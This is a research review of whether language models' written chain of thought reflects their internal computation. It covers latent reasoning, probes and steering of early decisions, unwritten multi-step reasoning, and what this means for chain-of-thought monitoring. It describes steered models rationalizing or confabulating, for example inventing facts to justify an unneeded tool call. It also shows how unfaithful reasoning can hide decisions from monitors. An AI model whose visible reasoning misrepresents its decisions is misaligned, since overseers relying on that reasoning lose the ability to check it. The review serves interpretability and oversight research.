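Coconut is the best known of the models that feed their final activation back in as input instead of writing a word. These "continuous thoughts" are attractive because one vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one (*The Weight of Silence*, 2026). During training, continuous vectors gradually replace written steps (*Thinking Without Words*, 2026). A related method, CODI, trains a model to give the correct answer while matching its activations at certain steps to those of a model that writes its reasoning (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

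Such a model can solve a problem while writing only the answer, but this does not show that it used the continuous vectors to do so. It might have learned during training to answer from the question directly. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested this by removing, editing and exchanging the vectors:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
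| Removing all continuous vectors | 10.7% |
| Keeping only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Rotating an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudging an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Using the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Using the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Almost nine out of ten answers stayed the same with no vectors, so for most problems the results are evidence against Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the vectors are faithful, compressed records of reasoning steps and that the early ones are critical. The evidence that the first vector is critical is a difference of two percentage points.

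Swapping in vectors from a different problem changed fewer answers than removing the vectors did. Having something in those positions seems to matter, but what the vectors contain hardly affects the answer. With written reasoning, swapping in the text from another problem changed nearly every answer.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the exchange as a transfer of plans, because the model shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. If that figure counts how often the other answer became more likely, chance alone would produce about half.

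The targeted edits show that the vectors can influence the answer, which is evidence of sufficiency, but the removal test shows that the vectors are rarely necessary. The edits also follow the gradient of the correct answer's probability, so the researchers again used the answer to choose the intervention. A vector found this way could change the output even if the model makes little use of it without the intervention.

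Chang and colleagues also found that a linear map could recover much of a written step's representation from the corresponding continuous vectors, but the removal test suggests that the model mostly answers without using them. *The Weight of Silence* argues similarly that a chess model's trained weights matter more than its continuous scratchpad. Models of this kind may still do a lot of unwritten reasoning, but much of it could happen in ordinary forward passes.

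### What frontier models solve without writing

The amount of reasoning that ordinary models can do without writing it out has grown quickly. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using 43 benchmarks and preventing the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long those tasks take people with a calculator, pencil and paper.

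For GPT-5.5 this time was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days). A second measure counts the tokens that another model, o3-mini, needs to solve a problem in writing. GPT-5.5 solved half of the problems for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens. Many of those tokens may not have helped o3-mini reach its answer, so GPT-5.5 may have done less than 1,500 tokens' worth of reasoning in its activations.

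Human time is also only a rough guide to how many dependent steps a model performs. Some of the questions test recall, and a model may look up or compute in parallel what a person works out in order. For some benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times. On the other hand, Ward and colleagues point out that forcing immediate answers may put reasoning models in an unfamiliar situation and understate their abilities.

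OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded the earlier trend within the same year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. The wider range is 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solves nearly all of the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken about 2.4 years, and reaching 40 would have taken 3.8. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups, so recall is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

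The architecture may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means running some layers more than once for each token. A fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and repeating layers loosens that limit. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does a base model that predicts text better. These findings don't show how much each factor contributed in Astra's case.

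This growth limits what we can learn from the steering experiments on small models. Llama 3.1 8B gets 9% of GSM8K problems right under Mehrafarin and Konstas's direct prompt and 24.5% under He and colleagues', so it may have little unwritten multi-step reasoning for a vector to change. A model that can solve problems that take people half an hour has far more of this reasoning. Steering might change it without changing the text, even though the evidence that it does so in smaller models is weak.

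## Decisions that form before the reasoning is written

A model that can solve a problem in its activations may also settle on an answer there before it writes any reasoning. Two groups of researchers have used probes to read these early decisions and steering to change them. Others have measured how early in the reasoning the answer stops changing.

### Predictable, committed and rationalized

An answer is predictable at a given point in the reasoning if a probe can use the model's activations there to predict the final answer better than chance. The model is committed to the answer if it would give the same answer even if its reasoning took a different course. The text is a rationalization if something else determined the answer and the model then wrote reasons to fit it.

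A model's answer can be predictable from the question without the model being committed to it before reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, nine of them in thinking mode. Predicting "walk" from the question alone would therefore be right 92% of the time, but that doesn't mean the model was committed to walking, since it sometimes recommended driving. When the model considers the weather and the effort before recommending a walk, those reasons are a rationalization only if it would have recommended walking without them.

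Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle read "walk" from the activations just before the recommendation in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it. But a model about to recommend driving should already have activations that favour "drive", so the oracle may just have picked up the topic of the question. Rewording the oracle's question also raised its hits on a simple test from 2 of 16 to 11 of 16.

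A probe that seems to detect a decision can also be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. In 96.6% of cases, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to name. Another, trained to find the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activation with one from just before a different candidate's name. The model then named that candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed.

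Han and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to predict with a probe than the next option the model would mention, even before it had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the correct answer. On some tasks, then, the final answer can be predicted early, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the model is committed to that answer.

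### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models decide to call a tool, such as a search engine, before they start reasoning. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. When2Call includes requests that a tool can handle, requests that lack necessary information and requests that no available tool can meet. BFCL combines requests that suit the available tools with requests that don't.

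A linear probe predicted the decision from activations just before the first reasoning token. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed up to a fifth of decisions. On BFCL, the probe could also have done well by recognizing which set a request came from, as could the probe that Sahoo and colleagues trained on three different benchmarks.

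The steering vector was the difference in mean activations, at that same early position, between requests that led to a tool call and requests that did not. The experimenters added or subtracted it while the model read the prompt and at every token the model then generated. They used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, or 10, 20 and 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. Each test used 100 held-out requests. These are the shares of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

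| Model and benchmark | Towards a call, thinking on | Towards a call, thinking off | Away from a call, thinking on | Away from a call, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 29% | 49% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 27% | 26% | 20% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | – | 11% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | – | 58% | – |

The abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although the lowest rate at full strength was 11%. As a control, the experimenters used a vector for true versus false from an unrelated logic task, and it flipped no decisions. So not every vector taken from a two-way choice flips decisions. They chose a task with activations of similar size, but the vectors may still have differed in length.

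Turning thinking off cut three of Qwen's four flip rates by about half or more. This suggests that steering does more than replace one ready-made decision with another, which should work just as well without the reasoning. The reasoning may help because the steered text argues for the new decision, or because the experimenters add the vector more times when the output is longer.

Steering also flipped decisions more often when the model's unsteered reasoning was longer. For Qwen on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for requests where steering produced a tool call and 158 where it did not. The pattern held in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth the lengths were almost equal. Steering may work best on decisions the model had not firmly settled, but the reason may again be that longer reasoning gives the vector more tokens to act on.

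### How researchers judged rationalization

One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that the volume tool must be what the user needed and set the volume to 100.

To measure how common such reasoning was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each steered response with the unsteered one. Both judges were told the direction of steering and chose among six categories: inventing facts to support the action, noting a constraint but dismissing it, hesitating more, wavering between actions, arguing smoothly for a different action, and no meaningful difference. The published counts cover only the responses on which both judges agreed, between 62% and 93% of the total.

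In total, the model invented facts or dismissed a constraint in 156 of the 161 flips towards a tool call, but in only 4 of the 88 flips away from one. In 61 of those 88, it hesitated more or wavered, and in the other 23 it argued smoothly for not calling the tool.

The text does often justify the steered decision, but part of this difference comes from the task. The rate of invention is high partly because, when a request lacks information or no tool fits, the model can hardly make a tool call without inventing something, though it can decline one without doing so.

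### Steering answers to yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar experiment on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each task had 500 questions for computing the direction and 500 for testing it.

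The direction was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no", taken at the last token before the reasoning. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measured how closely its activation pointed along this direction. The AUROC of these predictions was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social judgements, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic.

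To push correct "no" answers towards "yes", they added the direction at every generated token, with strengths from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. They subtracted it to push correct "yes" answers towards "no". For comparison, they used a new random vector for each question, with the same length as the direction and at right angles to it. The direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did in every model and task. According to Jo's summary, it flipped the answer in over half of cases.

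That figure should be compared with the random baseline, because random vectors eventually flipped about half of the answers too. A model that can no longer follow a yes-or-no question will guess, and half of its guesses will differ from its original answer. The flips are therefore most convincing at strengths where random vectors flip few answers. The gap between steering vectors and random vectors was widest in the 7B and 9B models, where random vectors had less effect. At high strengths, many responses contained no readable answer, and the flip rates exclude these.

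When an answer flipped, the text changed in one of several ways. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" claimed that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from false premises. In another, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. They call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

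GPT-5-mini sorted the steered responses into these categories. In a random sample of 200, it labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, but 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to choose falsehoods that suit its conclusion. That is fair for the 47 confabulated responses. The 108 with both faults look more like damaged reasoning, and their share grew with steering strength.

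Their other tests show that false reasoning can change a predictable answer, even when the model could reach that answer without written reasoning. For anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's answers almost perfectly, and replacing the model's reasoning with dots changed only 6% of them. Replacing the reasoning with a subtly false version changed 78%. Across all five models, false reasoning changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms.

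### When steering stays on until the answer

In both studies, the vector remained active while the model wrote its final answer or tool call, so it could have influenced the outcome directly at that point, whatever the model's state before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues shuffled which option letter meant "yes", so their vector couldn't just make the model favour a particular letter, but it could still make the model favour whichever option meant "yes".

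They acknowledge this problem. They also cite non-entailment, where correct reasoning is followed by the wrong option, as evidence that the answer can change without the written reasoning causing the change. But steering that pushed the model directly toward an answer would produce the same pattern. Confabulation is harder to explain this way because the text changes before the answer does, but the false text may have caused the new answer. Neither pattern shows that the early state determined the outcome.

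Experimenters can avoid the problem by changing an activation only once, before or near the start of the reasoning. They could also stop steering before the phrase that introduces the answer, as Cox and colleagues suggest for future work. In either case, they would still need to test whether the effect passed through the written reasoning.

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to make safe reasoning more likely and unsafe reasoning less likely in an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They added the vector once, at the third token, while the model was still writing its usual opening, "Okay, so I'm". On 273 harmful requests, the share of outputs with both safe reasoning and a safe answer rose from 29% to 82%.

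They then separated the effect of the edit from the effect of the word it produced. In 94% of cases, the edit changed the next word from "I" to "the". The full edit raised the share of safe outputs by 50.7 percentage points in this test. Changing that word without editing the activations raised it by 49.6 points. Editing the activations but keeping the original word had almost no effect (−0.2 points).

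So about 98% of the gain came from one changed word. Neither a direct effect on the final answer nor a hidden decision that persists apart from the text can explain this result. Researchers still need to run the same test on the reasoning feature from He and colleagues, which made "Let" the most likely first word. However, Zhang and colleagues trained their vector to change what the model writes, so a vector taken from an early decision, such as the one about tool calls, might behave differently if added only once.

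Their results also show that the best position for detecting a decision may differ from the best position for changing it. A probe for unsafe outputs improved from an AUROC of 0.65 on the prompt to 0.75 at the fifth reasoning token. Adding the same steering vector at the second to sixth tokens raised safety by 27 to 55 points, but adding it at the next three raised safety by only 8 to 12 points.

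Moving reasoning text from one decision to another gives further evidence that the text influences the model's choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one run with reasoning from another run in which the model had chosen a different action. When forced to choose immediately, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action chosen in the run that supplied the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action chosen in the run that supplied the prompt. This held even with only the first tenth of the transplanted reasoning. However, that reasoning may have contained facts about the other situation, so the model could have been responding to new information.

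### How soon answers stop changing

Other studies leave the activations alone and measure when the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues forced three models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. Let pᵢ be the probability of the model's likeliest answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

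i* = the i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

Every chain has a largest rise, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the model decided suddenly. But in gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

The models settled on these answers partway through their reasoning. Scalena and colleagues had excluded problems that a model already answered correctly without reasoning, and problems where reasoning barely raised its confidence. Most of the answers they studied therefore required the reasoning before the boundary.

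They also trained probes to detect the boundary from activations, so that the model could stop there. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, with what they call negligible impact on performance, but the detailed results are more mixed. On MATH, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal cut tokens by 39% but kept only 89% of the model's usual accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut tokens by 26% and kept 98% of that accuracy. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, while tokens fell by only 6%.

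An answer that stops changing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a model checks its result and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, but the check might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied when models decide whether to refuse a request. They tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand benign ones. A probe on the first reasoning token predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, though the word itself was almost no help in predicting it.

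For each prompt, the researchers also sampled eight chains of thought, cut each one at several points and generated eight responses from each cut. They scored agreement with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. The score is 0 when all responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. A score of 0.2 means that about one response in 19 differs from the rest. But the score only measures agreement among responses from the same cut. If the model answered immediately after each cut, a chain that always led to refusal at one cut and to compliance at a later one would score 0 at both.

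A more direct test is to compare runs with and without thinking. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, the majority outcome over 32 responses stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, so thinking changed it for up to 30%, which is more than "rarely". With thinking, each model became either more willing to comply with both harmful and benign requests or more likely to refuse both, so the changes did not make the models better at telling the two apart.

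Ri and colleagues also looked for places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and found them in 15% to 34% of chains. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the response, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of responses already agreed. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested.

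### Which tasks need the text

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced answers after each sentence on four kinds of task. These are the shares of problems on which the answer never changed, starting from the answer given without any reasoning:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87–99% |
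| Multiple choice | 59% | 50–68% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 54–88% |
| Numeric answer | 19% | 8–31% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions overall but on 81% of numeric problems, so the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A calculation usually takes several dependent steps, while choosing among a few options often takes one judgement. The tool-calling study may therefore have tested a kind of decision that models tend to make early.

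How early a model settles on its answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B often had their final answer early on easy questions that mainly test recall, while the reasoning contributed more to the answer on hard science questions. Stopping the reasoning early saved up to 80% of tokens on the easy set and up to 30% on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

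Scalena and colleagues instead report that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty. The two findings are compatible, because leaving out problems that models can solve without reasoning removes many of the easy questions, where early answers are most common. Datta and colleagues found that even on very hard benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. Models need more reasoning to settle on an answer to a hard problem, but they still often write a good deal afterward.

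A weak early signal doesn't always mean that the written reasoning matters more. Cox and colleagues attribute their low probe scores on logic to reasoning helping most on that task. But of their five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, rising from 65% to 90%, and also had the highest early probe score. A model may have partial information about an answer and still need to write out the steps to get it right reliably.

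Whether a model commits to a decision early can also depend on whether reasoning is switched on. *Why2Speak* studied a model that decides whether to intervene. With reasoning off, a probe on the model's activations at the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier given only the text. With reasoning on, activations before the reasoning predicted the decision little better than the text did. The decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning, where the AUROC reached 0.976.

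## What steering can and cannot show about mechanism

Steering can make a model start reasoning in writing, change how much a written step affects its answer and reverse a decision. Researchers often go on to conclude that the direction they used is part of how the model reasons. That conclusion rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Changing the direction changes the reasoning.
2. The effect is specific to that direction.
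3. The model varies the direction itself when nobody is steering it.
4. Later layers read the direction for the purpose in question.
5. So the direction is part of the mechanism.

### Which premises have support

The first two premises have good support for the TrueThinking direction in the 7B Qwen model, but less in the 8B Llama model. They also hold fairly well for the single feature that starts written reasoning in that Llama model. However, both interventions changed something narrower than the reasoning as a whole. Steering with the TrueThinking direction changed how much influence a step's content had, and steering with the single feature made the model start writing steps.

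Steering can't show that a model varies its activations along a direction on its own, because the experimenter sets the value. The TrueThinking direction is computed from natural activations, so in the examples used to compute it, high-scoring steps lie further along it on average. But any two groups of steps differ a little on average, and a few unusual steps can produce much of the difference. A better test would measure how far new, unsteered steps lie along the direction and check whether this predicts their True-Thinking Scores. He and colleagues' measurements of the Llama feature count against the premise that the model varies it on its own, since the feature seems to be nearly inactive in most outputs where the model reasons step by step.

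To show that later layers normally use a direction, researchers have to remove the natural variation along it and see whether the behaviour changes. Setting each step's component along the direction to the average for decorative steps would remove only that variation. Subtracting a vector may instead produce values that never occur in the model, as when subtracting 5 from a component of 1 gives −4. He and colleagues' suppression test doesn't show that later layers normally use the direction, because it may have damaged the model more generally. The fourth premise is therefore still open for both interventions.

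Even a large gain in accuracy doesn't show what a direction represents. Ma and colleagues argue that steering performance doesn't reliably show that a feature encodes reasoning, because simple wording changes can substantially improve scores on the same benchmarks. If adding the word "wait" raises a score, a feature that makes "wait" more likely may raise it too, whatever else the feature represents.

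### A control variable and the computation it governs

Suppose all four premises held. The direction would then be part of the mechanism in the way that a switch is part of a machine. Write the model's answer as

y = F(x, s)

where x is the question and s is the activation's component along the direction. Steering shows how y changes when s changes. It says little about how F gets from the question to the answer. Imagine two models that both start solving a problem when s rises above 1. One adds 48 and 24 digit by digit, and the other has memorized the sum. Raising s makes both of them answer 72, so no experiment that changes only s could tell them apart.

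The TrueThinking direction may control how much weight the model gives a step, rather than whether it uses the step at all. In the invented pencil problem, suppose the question and the correct earlier steps favour 76 with log-odds of 2, and the altered step favours 75 with log-odds of 3. If the model gives the altered step a weight of 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in favour of 76. If steering raises the weight to 1, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the model answers 75. On this reading, the experiment shows that such a weight exists and can change, but not how the model arrives at the 2 and the 3.

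Bigelow and colleagues make a similar distinction between the prior belief, which steering changes, and the evidence in the input. If reasoning works like the personas they studied, a fixed vector could make a model more likely to reason without adding any information about the problem.

### What a circuit would add

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that carries out a specific computation. Finding one would tell researchers which components write a direction, which ones read it and what they do with it. Steering the residual stream makes this hard to work out, because, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out, it changes attention queries, keys and values and the outputs of the MLPs all at once. The paper studies a simpler case, in which the experimenter adds a vector r only to the query q. The attention score for a key k becomes

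(q + λr) · k / √d = q · k / √d + λ r · k / √d

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream can change an attention query q by Δq and a key k by Δk. This adds Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk to the attention score before the division by √d. The vector also changes other parts of the model's computation.

The best recent attempt to trace a steering vector through a model concerns refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that vectors computed by different methods work through a shared circuit. From the steered layer, the important connections lead mainly to attention values, MLPs and the final output layer. The route through attention values has a simple form. Suppose the experimenter adds v to every token's stream and the attention weights aⱼ stay the same. Ignoring normalization, a head that applies the matrix W to what it reads then changes its output by

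Σ aⱼW(hⱼ + v) − Σ aⱼWhⱼ = Wv

because the weights add up to 1. The head therefore adds the same vector whatever the prompt. When the researchers translated these vectors into words for Gemma 2 2B, some heads gave recognizable concepts across methods, but others did not. In some heads, the vector seemed to represent the opposite of the intended concept, which suggests that steering along one direction partly works against itself.

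This is progress on mechanism, but refusal is a much simpler behaviour than solving a problem. The TrueThinking direction may also work through a different mechanism. Zhao and colleagues add it only to the tokens of one step, so if a share p of a head's attention goes to that step, the head's output changes by pWv. Adding the direction also roughly tripled attention to the step, which would raise p and pass on more of the step's own content. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor He and colleagues traced a circuit for their interventions.

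*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the path of an added concept vector through a model that had to detect it. The vector began to affect MLP features in layer 38, immediately after the experimenters added it, and MLP features in layer 45 contributed strongly for nearly every concept. Attention contributed in layers 39 and 61. These results locate the signal but don't explain how the model turns it into a judgement.

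*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to written reasoning. It replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that imitate them using a few active features at a time. For selected sentences, it graphs how much each feature contributes to other features and to the next token, then compares each graph with the sentence's content. The graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Each graph also explains the prediction of only one token, while a chain of thought may contain thousands.

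A less detailed approach is to test whether direct answers and written reasoning depend on the same features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer questions both directly and after a chain of thought. They used one sparse autoencoder for both runs and found the features that were active in both just as the model gave its answer. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

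Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. The amount of overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted how much the overlap mattered. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for cases in general.

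The experiment shows what the direct answer depends on, and copying features into a run can't show this. But Wang and colleagues included only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, and they took the activations at the point where the model answers. Some of the shared features may just represent that answer. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability even if the two runs had reached it in unrelated ways. One test would be to compare the direct run with a chain of thought for a different question with the same answer.

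### Three roles for the text

Some researchers infer from steering that the chain of thought is not the real computation. Whether that is right depends on what the text does. It may serve as working memory, holding results that the model reads again later. It may be a trigger that gets the model to start or continue solving the problem. Or it may be a report of something the model has already worked out. These roles lead to different predictions:

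| Role | If researchers edit the text | If researchers steer the model |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Changing a needed result changes the answer | The answer changes if steering alters what the model writes or how strongly it uses it |
| Trigger | Wrong content does little harm if the form stays the same | Steering can stand in for the words that start the reasoning |
| Report | The answer stays the same | Changing the internal result changes the answer, even if the text is fixed |

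One chain can play all three roles. Take the problem about Natalia, who sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The words "Let's work this out" make a calculation likely to follow, though they contain no information about clips. When the model then writes "48/2 = 24", the 24 is a report, because the model had to compute it before writing it. The model can read that 24 from the text when it writes "48 + 24 = 72", so the number now serves as memory. If the model adds "So the total is indeed 72", that sentence may only be a report.

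A model can do all of its arithmetic in its activations and still need to write down some of the results to finish a long problem, so it is misleading to treat "the text" and "the real computation" as alternatives.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to map which parts of a chain depend on which. It treats the log-probability of each unit of text as a sum of contributions from earlier units:

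log P(unit j) ≈ bⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is removed. By default, the method estimates the weights by removing one unit at a time. In four reasoning models, the first and last steps had special influence, and the models may have referred back to the question in the middle and later parts of their reasoning. These patterns fit a mixture of roles better than a single one. However, removing one unit at a time misses results that appear twice.

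### The case that the text does the work

The best argument that the text serves as working memory is that only a limited number of dependent steps fit into one forward pass. Suppose a model can do at most k dependent steps per pass and a problem takes n. The model then needs at least n/k passes in sequence, and it has to carry results from one to the next through the text. With k = 4 and n = 20, it needs five passes and has to carry results forward four times. It may still write out all 20 steps, most of which are then not strictly necessary, but it could not solve the problem without writing anything. The model can therefore need the text even if a large share of the steps in it are decorative.

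The permutation task in He, Fan and colleagues' proof shows this limit in practice. The limit depends on the architecture. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times has an effective depth of 100, so it can do more dependent steps before it has to write anything. A fixed number of repeats raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The limit would disappear only if the model could repeat layers as often as a problem required. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra uses only a small amount of this recurrent depth, and OpenAI considers its effect on monitoring minimal so far.

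Zhao and colleagues removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains of thought on the MATH benchmark and had it answer from what was left. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest True-Thinking Scores preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the steps with the highest scores quickly lowered it. This is some evidence that the model depended on certain steps and could do without many of the others. Part of the drop from removing high-scoring steps may be trivial, since they probably include sentences that state the answer.

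Replacing a model's written reasoning had its most dramatic effect in driving. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into driving decisions or robot movements, usually writing their reasoning before they act. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version and left the images and the model itself unchanged. The model's F1 score for navigation, which combines missed and wrong decisions into one number, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. If the text had only reported a decision made without it, the score should have stayed near 72%.

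The 2026 experiments in which Cox, Chang and their colleagues gave models false or swapped reasoning point the same way.

These results show that models use the text in their context, but not that the reasoning happened in that text. A driving model trained to write its reasons and an action, such as "turn left", before acting could learn to copy the action and ignore the reasons. Researchers could test this by making the reasons wrong while leaving the stated action correct. If performance still collapsed, the model must be using more than the stated action.

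Lin and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning supports the correct decision d:

c = log p(d | image, prompt, reasoning) − log p(d | image, prompt, padding)

The padding has the same length as the reasoning but no content. If replacing the reasoning with padding lowered the probability of the correct decision from 0.8 to 0.4, c would be log 2, or about 0.69. A value near zero would mean that the model hardly used the reasoning, and a negative value would mean that the reasoning made the correct decision less likely.

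Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so that a model decided first and explained afterwards. These models did better than ones that reasoned first and ones that wrote no reasoning. Reasoning before acting helped weaker models, but it either made no difference to stronger ones or made them worse. The two orders also involve different training, so Lin and colleagues don't treat the comparison as proof of where the decision forms. They conclude only that text placed before an action can strongly affect it. Written reasoning can therefore affect what a model does even on a task the model would do better without it. This is unsurprising if choosing a turn takes few steps that depend on earlier ones.

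### The case against

Skeptics argue that a model's written steps often don't produce its answer. Zhao and colleagues found such "decorative" steps even in very large models, where they made up about 35% of steps on MATH for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. If the skeptics are right, someone who reads the chain of thought as a record of the computation will be misled about which steps mattered.

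He and colleagues base their broader view of reasoning as an internal mechanism partly on earlier work. A 2024 analysis by Bao and others suggests that a written chain does not necessarily produce the final answer. Boshi Wang and others showed in 2023 that chain-of-thought prompting can work even when the steps are invalid. He and colleagues argue that if invalid steps help, something beyond the content of the text must drive the reasoning.

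The second of these findings is weaker support than it seems. The invalid steps were in the worked examples given to the model, which then wrote its own steps for the new problem. So the examples may have triggered step-by-step writing, and the model may have used its own text as memory. The same applies to steering a model into reasoning, since the steered model also wrote its own steps.

There is better evidence that models compute with concepts they have not written down. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that answer questions about images. They estimated how a small change in an intermediate activation h affects the final one, using the average of the derivatives

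J = ∂h(final) / ∂h

over many inputs. This gave them directions for concepts, chosen for their effect on later layers and not only because they could be read from an activation. Changing a concept inside the model redirected its answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning. If a model sees a bicycle, for example, changing the internal concept to "car" should also change its answer about the number of wheels. Wang and colleagues similarly found that some of the shared features their models depended on did not appear in the written reasoning.

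So the chain of thought is an incomplete account of the computation, but the computation may still need the text. Huang and Wang's result concerns questions that models can handle internally. The limit on dependent steps matters only for problems too long to handle that way, and the share of such problems is shrinking as models improve.

### What follows for monitoring

Developers increasingly use one AI model to read another's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful behaviour. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of monitoring was promising but fragile. They acknowledged it would miss some misbehaviour, recommended using it alongside other safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than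 monitoring only its actions and outputs.

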